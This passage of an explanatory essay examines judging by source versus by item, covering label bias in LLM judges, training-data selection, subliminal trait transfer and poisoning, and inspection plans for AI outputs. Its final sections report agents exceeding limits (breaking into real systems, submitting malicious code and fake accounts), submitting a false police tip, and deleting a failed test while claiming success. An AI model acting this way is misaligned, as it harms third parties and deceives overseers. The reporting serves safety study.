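The multiplier reflects more than the journal's name. A famous journal has more readers, which would raise its papers' citations even if nobody cared about the name. Reviewers might also have improved the papers, though Traag thinks this unlikely to matter much, because published versions usually differ little from their preprints. The data also left out citations made by other preprints, so the early counts may be too low and the multipliers too high.

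When more than one journal prints the same text, improvements to the text can't explain a difference in citations. Traag cites several studies of such duplicates, including one of identical consensus statements, which found that the copy in the higher-impact journal was cited more often. Duplicates are rare and atypical, but the results of these studies agree with those from the preprints.

An evaluator who adds up a paper's journal and its citations is therefore partly counting the journal twice, which Waltman and Traag's simulation did not account for. Replacing the impact factor with each paper's own citation count doesn't remove the journal's influence either. Traag suggests that citations may be related to expert evaluations only through the journal, and cites two earlier analyses in which the relation disappeared once the researchers controlled for the journal.

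### Model names and LLM judges

The name of the source also affects how LLMs judge text. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write a short blog post on each of ten topics. The three models then judged all 30 posts without author labels, with the right labels, and with two sets of wrong labels.

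Posts generally did better when labelled "Claude" and worse when labelled "Gemini". Claude chose its own post as the best of three 47% of the time without labels, 60% with correct labels, and 18% when its posts were labelled "Gemini". Correct labels had the opposite effect on Gemini, which chose its own posts 45% of the time without labels and 11% with them. Saraf and colleagues report that labels moved votes by up to 50 percentage points, although the largest shift they describe in detail is about 41. Scores for specific qualities, such as coherence, moved by 12 points at most.

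The study covers only thirty posts and has no significance tests. Its use of real names also makes the result hard to interpret. When Claude prefers a post labelled "Claude", it may be favouring itself, or it may have learned from its training data that Claude writes well.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates these explanations. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. Each model did this 30 times. The models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the models only selected sentences and did not write any, a judge could not recognise its own style.

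In the first round, which had no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. This may partly reflect quality rather than self-preference, since nearly every other judge also liked the selections made by Kimi K2.6, the judge with the largest gap. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the harshness of the judges, a gap of 0.18 points remained. That gap disappeared when they left out two weak judges that gave almost everything one of two scores, and it was no longer significant when they kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them.

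In the second round, the judges scored selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Selections scored an average of 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, and all ten judges favoured the "own" label. The true source of the selection had no detectable effect. Six judges both raised their scores for "own" selections and lowered them for "other" ones. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" ones.

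Chae and colleagues repeated the second round with 90 research proposals and found a smaller effect, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Judges rated proposals labelled as their own as more novel but slightly less feasible.

Judges may still favour their own work when its source isn't labelled. They may recognise their own style in ordinary text, and Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates answers that share its mistakes. But much of what looks like self-preference may be a good model correctly recognising good work. The effect of labels is easier to reduce. When an AI agent reviews code it has just written, the conversation identifies the code as its own. The user could give the code to a fresh copy of the model without saying who wrote it, although Chae and colleagues say that whether hiding the author reliably removes the bias still needs testing.

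### Judges who don't mention the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's explanation reveals a label effect. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, each had to pick the better of two texts and give a reason. The researchers attached a made-up source to each text, then swapped the two sources and asked again.

Judges comparing pairs of creative texts chose the same text 7 to 45 percentage points more often when it was labelled "human" and its rival "LLM" than when the labels were swapped. Yet they mentioned the supposed source in at most 2% of their explanations. GPT-4o preferred experts to unknown sources by 18 points on factual questions but never gave the source as a reason.

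Labels describing the author as educated or uneducated had even larger effects, up to 74 points for one model. The author's supposed gender made almost no difference.

A judge that mentions a label can still be biased by it. When Marioriyad and colleagues labelled texts as written in 1950 or 2025, two models' explanations often mentioned the date on factual questions, but the date still shifted their choices by more than 30 points. Swapping the labels and checking whether the verdict changes is a better way to find out whether a judge is using them than reading its explanation.

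### What blinding can and can't do

Hiding the source may not solve the problem, because a judge might still guess it. Tomkins and colleagues cite work by Hill and Provost in which a program identified who wrote an anonymous paper 40–50% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier papers. Many papers are also online before review, so a referee can find them by searching for the title. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because anonymity was hard to maintain.

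AI outputs have similar traces. A simple program could name the right model from its story selections 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, even though the selections contained no text by the models. The judges showed no sign of using these traces, so a source that a program can identify may still be hidden from the judge. For the research proposals, Chae and colleagues had another model rewrite everything in a uniform style. This hides more about the source, but it can also change the content, and it makes no sense when the judge should also assess style.

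Blinding works less well when it is optional. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals that encouraged authors to hide their names, and found that prestigious first authors were less likely to do so. A referee who notices this could take an anonymous paper as a sign that its author isn't famous.

Hiding a source's name also hides its record, which is real evidence. The economists' association worried that referees would have less information, for instance about authors' conflicts of interest. *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) describes a study in which double-blind review reduced the advantage of prestigious authors less than the researchers had hoped, and reviewers disagreed more about the same paper.

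Reviews are not necessarily worse when reviewers disagree more. If two reviewers both like a paper because they recognise its author, the second opinion adds little to the first, as with the guru's followers in Goldman's example. To tell whether names make reviews more accurate, one has to compare the reviews with later outcomes.

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* compared ratings made with and without authors' names for 530 conference submissions. Both sets of ratings predicted about equally well which papers would eventually be published and which posters the judges would like. The two processes agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, but much of that disagreement was ordinary noise. In this case, hiding the names didn't reduce accuracy much. Later publication is an imperfect test, however, because a famous name may also help a paper get published.

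### Scoring first and adding the source afterwards

An evaluator can hide the source from the judge and still use it. The judge scores the item without seeing the name, and the evaluator then combines that score with the source's average, using the weighting rule from the section on averages and checks. The source then counts once, with a weight the evaluator has chosen.

If a reviewer knows the source, the evaluator can end up counting it twice. Suppose that items from the same source vary as much in quality as a single reviewer's score varies through error. The rule then gives half the weight to one blind score and half to the source's average. A reviewer who knows the source and moves their score halfway towards that average has already made this adjustment, so with a single reviewer the weighting is right. But if the evaluator doesn't realise this and makes the adjustment again, the source's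 weight rises to 75%.

When several reviewers know the source, averaging their scores gives it too much weight, even if the evaluator makes no further adjustment for it. Four independent blind scores contain more information than one, so the source should affect the combined judgement less. But if each reviewer has already moved their score halfway towards the source's average, the average of their scores has also moved halfway.

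| Number of reviewers | Weight the source should have | Weight if reviewers saw the name | Weight if the evaluator then adds the source again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% | 55% |

This can change which item ranks higher. Suppose four blind reviewers score two items. The first gets an average of 75 and comes from a source whose items average 60. The second gets an average of 68 and comes from a source whose items average 70. With the right weights on the reviewers' average and the source's average, the estimates are 72 and 68.4, so the first item ranks higher. If the reviewers had seen the sources' names, their scores would average 67.5 and 69, and the second item would rank higher.

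When AI outputs are either right or wrong, a label can make a reviewer too lenient. In the earlier example, a model got 80% of its answers right and a blind reviewer judged 75% of answers correctly, so 92% of the answers that passed were right. If a reviewer who knows the model's reputation passes 90% of its right answers but also half of its wrong ones, then 720 right answers and 100 wrong ones pass out of every 1,000. That is twice as many wrong answers as the blind reviewer passed, and only 88% of the passed answers are right.

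If reviewers score the work before they see its source, the source's average should also come from blind scores of similar work, or the label effect returns through the average. The evaluator needs to estimate the reviewers' error, which they can do from how much blind reviewers disagree about the same items. Somebody other than the reviewers can keep the names and check for conflicts of interest.

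Reviewers should also record their scores before they learn the names. At the web search conference, all reviewers could see the authors' names once scoring ended and discussion began. Those who had scored blind then changed 41 scores, about 4% of their total, and those who had seen the names from the start changed 32, a difference that could easily be chance. Learning the names therefore seems to have had little effect on scores already recorded. However, the final decisions came after the names were known, and the experiment didn't measure how the names affected those decisions.

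The effect of a source's name is easier to measure and avoid with an LLM judge than with people. A person who has seen the name can't score the item again as if they hadn't, but a new copy of the model can, because it has no memory of the first reading. The user can have the model score the same items with the right name, a wrong name and no name, and so measure the name's effect directly. In actual use, the judge is given only the item, and an ordinary program adds the source's average afterwards.

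## Choosing training data by source or by item

People who assemble training data also choose between judging by source and judging by item. For web text, the source is the website and the item is a single page. For synthetic data, the source is the teacher model and the item is a single sample it generated. Unlike hiring committees, people who assemble training data can train one model on data chosen by source and another on data chosen by item, then compare the two models.

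### Websites and pages

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. Many projects start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard most of it. The first selection has to be by site, because a crawler must select pages before it downloads them.

The next step is often a blocklist. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how the developers of a small German language model excluded addresses on a public list of adult, malware, phishing, fake news and other sites. This takes little compute, since a program only has to compare the address with the list and can reject a page before extracting any text. But it removes very little text, only 0.26% in *FLUX* (2026), which used the same list.

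Most of the selection therefore happens page by page. Simple rules remove pages that repeat themselves or contain few ordinary words, then a trained classifier scores the rest. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) cites the DCLM project, whose classifier learned to separate curated text from generic web text. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops it if any of the four scores is too low. That step alone cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

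A classifier's score is only a stand-in for quality, like a citation count. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining. It gives each site the median score of its pages, so a site's reputation summarizes checks of individual pages, much as a journal's impact factor summarizes citations. The sample had 3.01 million pages from 532,628 sites, or fewer than six pages per site on average, so many medians must be imprecise.

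Large sites are easier to judge. In the dataset behind *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), 0.2% of the sites supplied 41.6% of the data, with roughly 1,000 documents or more each. The top 2%, with more than 100 documents each, supplied 65.1%. A team could build a good track record for the sites behind about two thirds of the data, but would have much less evidence about the rest. Under the weighting rule, a site should count for a lot if its pages are alike, as in an encyclopedia, and for little if it hosts thousands of unrelated blogs.

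### Whether strict page filters help

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested researchers' general assumption that strict page filters make better models. They took 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50% of the text, and the strictest, the DCLM method, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version and measured how well the models predicted other text.

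The unfiltered text gave the worst results when computing power was limited, but the best when the model had at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and enough training. Some models improved when Mohri and colleagues added pages with the words in random order. A strict filter throws out useful text along with the junk, and a large enough model seems able to learn from the mixture. The strictest filter also left only about 14 million tokens, so the models had to train on them many times.

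Developers can't drop their filters yet. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full archive of 240 trillion tokens might start to beat training on a filtered version at about $10^{30}$ calculations. A million chips that each performed $10^{15}$ calculations a second would take about 32 years to do that many.

The result also depends on the kind of bad text. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text could do harm if it looked just like high-quality text, but they don't find much of it in Common Crawl. A classifier that rewards good writing would probably let such pages through, while a list of fake news sites could block them. For this defect, even a crude judgement of the source may work better than a sophisticated check of each page.

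### Training with the address attached

A team can also keep the page and show the model where it came from. In 2025 several groups tried putting each page's URL before its text during pretraining. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched the average score across nine tests of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Adding a quality score or topic category instead did not noticeably speed up training.

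*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports that short topic descriptions written by a model, such as "Technology leader biography", worked about as well as site names, so the benefit of site names may not be good evidence for the value of the source. A fixed set of categories didn't help, possibly because they were less specific than the descriptions. The paper suggests that labels may help the model learn which sources or topics are useful and give them more weight, or may simply group similar documents together.

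The experiments also disagree about how much of the address is needed. *Metadata Conditioning* found that the site's name did about as well as the full address. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the name helped, but less than the full address. It explains that the site's name usually indicates a page's format and quality, while the rest of the address usually indicates its topic. An address therefore partly describes the item itself, so its usefulness doesn't show that the site's reputation helps.

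### Do stronger models make better teachers?

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A teacher model often writes these examples.

In early 2025, developers training a model to reason usually used answers from DeepSeek-R1. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two other models by training copies of the same small model on 31,600 answers from each. With maths questions, training on QwQ-32B's answers gave an average score of 44.2% over eight tests in maths, code and science, compared with 41.6% for DeepSeek-R1's answers and 30.6% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus's. DeepSeek-R1 itself, however, had scored 8 to 23 percentage points higher than QwQ-32B on three of those tests.

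All three teachers are now out of date, but a newer experiment with coding agents had a more extreme result. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had five teachers work through tasks on a computer and trained a small student on 10,000 of each teacher's recorded attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on the benchmarks but was the worst teacher.

| Teacher | Student's score, SWE-bench Verified | Student's score, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Student's average, three benchmarks |
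|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 8.2% | 18.6% |
| GLM 5 | 33.0% | 7.5% | 18.3% |
| GLM 4.7 (compressed) | 28.0% | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| GLM 4.6 (compressed) | 26.0% | 6.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 3.8% | 11.9% |

One possible reason is that OpenAI doesn't release its models' full reasoning, so a student sees what the teacher did but not why. Another is that students learn more easily from a teacher whose style resembles their own. This fits QwQ-32B and its student, which both came from Alibaba's Qwen family, but resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because the best teachers in the table also had a Qwen student and came from other companies.

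Other evidence favours strong teachers. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that the student's quality depended mainly on the size of the model that generated the data, and less on how the samples were filtered. The study of proof-writing models mentioned at the beginning also favoured the stronger teacher. These findings are compatible with the table if a large gap in ability matters but the order of several strong models doesn't.

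A model's test scores measure how well it solves problems, but the developer needs to know how well it teaches other models. A small trial can measure this. Each trial student in *OpenThoughts-Agent* took the equivalent of 160 hours of computing on a single chip, which is little compared with a full training run.

Where the tasks came from mattered more than which model was the teacher. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 ways of obtaining tasks, and the student model's score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32%. In the 2025 experiments, the best and worst sources of coding questions were 17 points apart on average. A team that records only which model wrote the answers leaves out an important part of the source.

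Item-level filters had mixed results. Guha and colleagues gained 4 points in maths and 6 in code when they used a language model to help select questions by apparent difficulty or answer length, instead of selecting them at random. But filtering the answers didn't help. On maths questions, student models trained on answers that a GPT model had verified averaged 40.0%, compared with 41.6% for a random selection of the same size. Either the verifier was poor, or a wrong answer can still contain reasoning worth learning from.

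### A cheaper teacher and a good filter

A filter can still change which teacher is the better buy. Suppose 80% of teacher A's samples are right and each costs 1 unit, while 60% of teacher B's are right and each costs 0.2 units. A filter, such as a set of software tests, keeps 95% of the right samples and 10% of the wrong ones. From 1,000 samples per teacher, it keeps 760 right and 20 wrong from A, and 570 right and 40 wrong from B.

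| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 80% | 60% |
| Correct after filtering | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| Cost of each correct sample kept | 1.32 | 0.35 |

The filter shrinks the gap between the teachers from 20 points to 4, and the same money buys nearly four times as many correct samples from B as from A. If the team spends some of the saving on a second filter with the same error rates but independent mistakes, B's data become 99.3% correct and cost 0.37 units per correct sample, making them both more accurate and cheaper than A's data after one filter. If the second filter makes the same mistakes as the first, it removes none of the remaining errors.

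Checking costs money too. With one filter, B stays cheaper per correct sample unless each check costs more than 2.2 units, which could happen if specialists have to read every sample.

Whether the lost purity matters depends on the kind of errors. Scattered mistakes may do little damage in a large dataset, but mistakes that follow a pattern are worse because a student can learn the pattern. If B always misreads the same kind of contract clause and the filter always misses the errors, the student will probably misread those clauses too.

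The average can also hide a problem with hard tasks. If half the tasks are easy and both teachers always get those right, A is right on 60% of the hard tasks and B on 20%. After filtering, 93% of A's samples for hard tasks are correct, but only 70% of B's are. That is a serious loss if hard tasks make the best training data, as the results with selected questions suggest. A team could use B for the easy tasks and pay for A on the hard ones.

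Without a filter, 40% of B's samples are wrong, and adding more samples doesn't change the proportion. A poor filter helps only a little. One that keeps 80% of right samples and 50% of wrong ones leaves A's data 86% correct and B's 71%. The choice of data then has to depend mostly on the teacher's track record, as the weighting rule implies for any noisy check. This is common with advice or essays, which no program can test for correctness.

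Knowing where a sample came from can also improve the filter. Many synthetic samples start from a document, which the teacher might turn into a question and answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the stronger LLM judges were better at deciding whether a sample was faithful when they had the exact passage it came from.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A good enough reader could find every defect discussed so far in the sample itself. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an exception they called **subliminal learning**, in which a student model acquired a teacher model's trait from data that had no visible connection with it. *Nature* published the study in 2026, and Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* gives an account of it.

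The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by training it or instructing it to love owls.
2. They have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and delete any reply with words in it.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student tended to choose the owl, although its training data contained only numbers. In a second experiment, the teachers gave malicious answers. Students trained on their numbers were more likely to give unethical or dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

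Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the filtering might have missed some references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers couldn't match them to the traits better than chance. A later experiment supports Cloud. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave a language model examples of the number data and had it spend many rounds proposing the instruction behind them. It didn't name the right animal in any of 20 runs.

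In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how numbers can pass on a preference. While a model processes text, it produces internal values called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts these values in a particular direction. The shift makes the model favour cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that starts as a copy of the same model can match those picks by learning the same shift, and then it favours cats too.

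To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction. Students trained on the resulting numbers showed almost none of the trait. Students acquired the trait when the researchers added the shift without the instruction. Other models represent cats with a different direction, so the same numbers don't usually affect them. That would explain why the original experiments worked only when teacher and student were very similar, such as two versions of the same base model.

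### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect reliably passes on behaviour. LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

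It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message. In one setup, a student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt used in training, 13% with no system prompt, and 20% with one that called the model ChatGPT.

Calling the effect an artifact may be too strong, though. Hu, Koyejo and Potts didn't use the usual LoRA method but trained only the part of the model that turns words into activations, and they got larger effects, even on Llama models that had shown little effect before. Cloud's team also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't publish. A developer who fine-tunes a whole model probably faces less risk, but it would be rash to assume there is none.

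The trait can also pass beyond the first student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to prefer owls and made a chain of ten students, each a fresh copy of the base model trained on the previous one's numbers. The first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers about animals and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 attempts. These figures are averages over three chains, and Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because the filter kept most of their output, so a typical chain might pass on less of the preference.

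When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their activations still pointed in the owl direction on every test question. A developer who tested such a student under only one system prompt could conclude that the trait was gone.

The student may not show the trait an auditor is looking for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that students sometimes moved towards a related colour instead of the teacher's.

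### Selection is part of the origin

A dataset can carry a trait even if a teacher model wrote none of it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts took an existing collection of 740,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better, and used a model to help select 25,000 pairs that subtly favoured flattery or malice. The selected pairs looked unrelated to either trait, but all five models trained on them showed more of the trait than when trained on a random selection. Four of the five were unrelated to the model that helped choose the pairs, so a trait can transfer without a shared base model.

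Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained a small Llama model on numbers from an ordinary random number generator. Leaving out a chosen 27% of the numbers raised the rate at which the model named the elephant as its favourite animal from 17% to 80%, while leaving out a random 27% made almost no difference. The research is preliminary, and the numbers that worked varied between models and even between training runs. But a record that gave the data's source as "random number generator" would be accurate and still omit the selection that caused the change.

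### What a record of origin should include

On this evidence, a useful record for each synthetic sample would name the teacher model, its version and its base model, the prompt, and every step that selected or rewrote the sample. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) supports including the prompt, since both the prompts and the generating model affected which traits the student models in that study acquired.

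If a team doesn't record which model produced each sample, it is hard to work out later. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a program to recognise which model had written passages about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a rewrite in another style. Many pipelines paraphrase their samples for variety, so a team that discovers a fault in one teacher may be unable to find that teacher's samples unless it labelled them at the start. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that, for synthetic speech, it is unclear which data caused a model's behaviour without the history of how each item was generated.

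The table compares what a filter and a good record can reveal.

| Defect | Filter that examines one sample | Record of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer or faulty code | Detects it if a reliable test exists | Gives only a probability |
| Garbled or repetitive page | Detects it | Gives a hint at most |
| Well-written but false page | Often misses it | Helps if the site is known for such pages |
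| Trait hidden in a teacher's outputs | Misses it | Shows whether teacher and student share a base model |
| Trait introduced by selection | Misses it | Helps only if it includes the selection step |
| Fault discovered in a teacher later | Misses samples that look normal | Identifies every sample from that teacher |

A record can show that a dataset is at risk of carrying a hidden trait, but a team has to examine the dataset as a whole to find out whether it does. Hu, Koyejo and Potts's method searches for the instruction under which a model would be most likely to produce the data. It identified the teacher's preferred animal in 18 of 20 runs, but was much less reliable when the researchers had created the preference by changing the teacher's activations directly.

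The team should run such tests on the final mixture. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and cause misbehaviour in another.

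## When a track record justifies less checking

Anyone who receives an AI output can use it unchecked, check it first, or reject it unchecked. The weighting rule combines the result of a check with the source's average once the evaluator has both. But checks take time and money, and if a source's record is good enough, the evaluator may not need to check every output.

### Accept, check or refuse

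Let $p$ be the chance that an item is faulty, $L$ the loss when a faulty item gets through, $c$ the cost of a check, and $d$ the chance that the check detects a fault. Someone who accepts everything loses $pL$ per item on average. Someone who checks everything pays $c$ and still loses $p(1-d)L$, because the check misses some faults. Checking is therefore worth its cost when

$$p \times L \times d > c$$

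Suppose checking a piece of AI-written code costs 5 dollars and catches 80% of failures, and a failure that gets through costs 1,000 dollars. The check costs as much as it saves on average when the model's failure rate $p$ is $5 \div (1{,}000 \times 0.8)$, which is 0.625%, or one item in 160. If the model fails more often than that, the team should check the model's work.

Whether to refuse also depends on what a sound item is worth. The table shows the average gain or loss per item in dollars, assuming that a sound item is worth 20 dollars and that the check never rejects one.

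| Failure rate | Accept unchecked | Check first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18.0 | 14.6 | 0 |
| 2% | −0.4 | 10.6 | 0 |
| 10% | −82.0 | −7.0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the team should accept items unchecked up to a failure rate of 0.625%, check them up to about 6.8%, and refuse them above that.

If checking an item costs 5 dollars and a sound item is worth only 4, checking is never worthwhile. The team should accept everything if fewer than about 0.4% of items fail, and otherwise refuse everything. Volunteers who receive many small contributions from strangers are often in this position, so a ban can be reasonable even if most contributions are good.

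### How long a clean record has to be

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the team has to estimate it from the record. If each item fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ items in a row all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

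If $n$ independent items contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

The team needs 480 clean items ($3 \div 0.00625$) to get the bound down to 0.625%. If a failure would cost a million dollars, the break-even failure rate drops to 0.000625% and the team needs 480,000. At 5 dollars each, those checks would cost 2.4 million dollars, and the developer would probably replace the model before the team finished.

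One failure in the record raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$, so instead of 480 items the team would need about 760 after one failure or 1,010 after two. The team also needs more items if its check missed some failures. If it built the record with the same check that catches only 80% of failures, it needs 600 items with no failures found.

A team that cares only about its average costs could stop checking sooner. If it first assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, its expected failure rate after $n$ clean items is $1/(n+2)$, which falls to 0.625% after 158 items. But that assumption is arbitrary, and the rule of three doesn't depend on it.

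### Adjusting inspection to the results

Factories have long dealt with this problem through **acceptance sampling**, in which a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch of parts and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains few enough defects. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, the buyer switches from normal to tightened inspection if two of five consecutive batches fail, and returns to normal after five batches in a row pass. A long run of good batches from a steady production line allows reduced inspection, but a single rejected batch ends it. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting batches until the supplier has fixed the problem.

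AI outputs often arrive one at a time, so they suit an inspection plan that Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published in 1943. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row have passed, then checks only a random fraction of the items that follow. As soon as a checked item fails, the inspector goes back to checking everything.

The table shows the long-run results if the set number is 100, the fraction is one in ten, and the checks are perfect.

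| True failure rate | Share of items checked | Failures that get through, per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 23% | 7.7 |
| 2% | 46% | 10.9 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.5 |

The inspector doesn't need to know the failure rate in advance. A good source soon gets out of full inspection, while a bad one fails so often that it hardly ever does. The most failures get through from sources in between, but even for those the average is no more than about 11 per 1,000 items.

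These settings would be too lenient for the team that loses 1,000 dollars per failure. At a 2% failure rate, it would lose almost 11 dollars per item from failures to save less than 3 dollars in checks. It should require a longer clean run or keep checking a larger fraction.

The plan also keeps some random checks in place, so the team will eventually notice if a model gets worse. A team that accepts everything may find out only from a serious failure.

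### What makes a record usable

The arithmetic is only as good as the record. For a clean record to justify less checking, it has to meet these conditions:

- It comes from the same version of the model, since GPT-4's accuracy on one kind of question changed greatly within three months under the same name.
- It covers tasks similar to the next one.
- Somebody would have noticed the failures.
- Failures do not come in clusters.
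- The model behaves the same whether or not somebody is testing it.

Unnoticed failures are probably the most common problem. Half of the easily tested claims about fruit flies had no recorded failures only because nobody had tested them, and the same can be true of an AI output.

In July 2026, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), this happened on July 18 and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, so the model's record didn't include it for 72 days.

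Even a deliberate search can miss failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The scan found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. That incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August.

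Sometimes an output hides a failure. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used an LLM judge to look for agents that exaggerated their success in real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The judge found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset, but in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works.

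If each severe case cost $1,000, the break-even rate would be 0.625%. The public sessions were well above that rate and Transluce's were well below it, so a team can't assume that a failure rate measured elsewhere applies to its own work. The two sets of sessions involved different models and users, so Zhang's figures don't show why the rates differ.

### When failures come in clusters

The rule of three treats every item as a separate piece of evidence. If the 480 clean items are really 24 projects with 20 items each, and the items in a project always succeed or fail together, the team has only 24 pieces of evidence. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 12%, not 0.625%. For groups of $m$ items with correlation $\rho$ between items in the same group, a rough formula for the number of independent items is

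$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 480 items to about 166, which raises the bound to 1.8%.

A security exercise in July 2026 shows how strongly failures can cluster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, told several models to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data, and deliberately left internet access on. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

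AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, so they occurred in one of the other 79.

The failures clustered by model. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, and the other models together did so in 1.3% of theirs. Someone who knew only the overall rate of 8% for "AI agents" would have badly misjudged both. The failures also clustered within runs, with almost two out-of-bounds actions per affected run. All 122 runs used the same challenge, so they provide little evidence of how often the models would do this elsewhere.

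Failures can also cluster by situation. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no cases as severe as the four it already knew about. All four happened in security tests built by one outside partner, where Claude had been told it had no internet access but a configuration error had given it access. Most of the transcripts presumably never put Claude in a comparable situation, so a rate of four in 481 million doesn't show how it would behave in one.

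A long record of harmless work is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in rare, high-stakes situations, and the user may not realise when such a situation has begun. Users can partly address this by keeping separate records for different kinds of task, and by deciding how much to check based on what the agent could damage, such as files, money or other people's systems, as well as how often it has failed.

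### When behaviour depends on being tested

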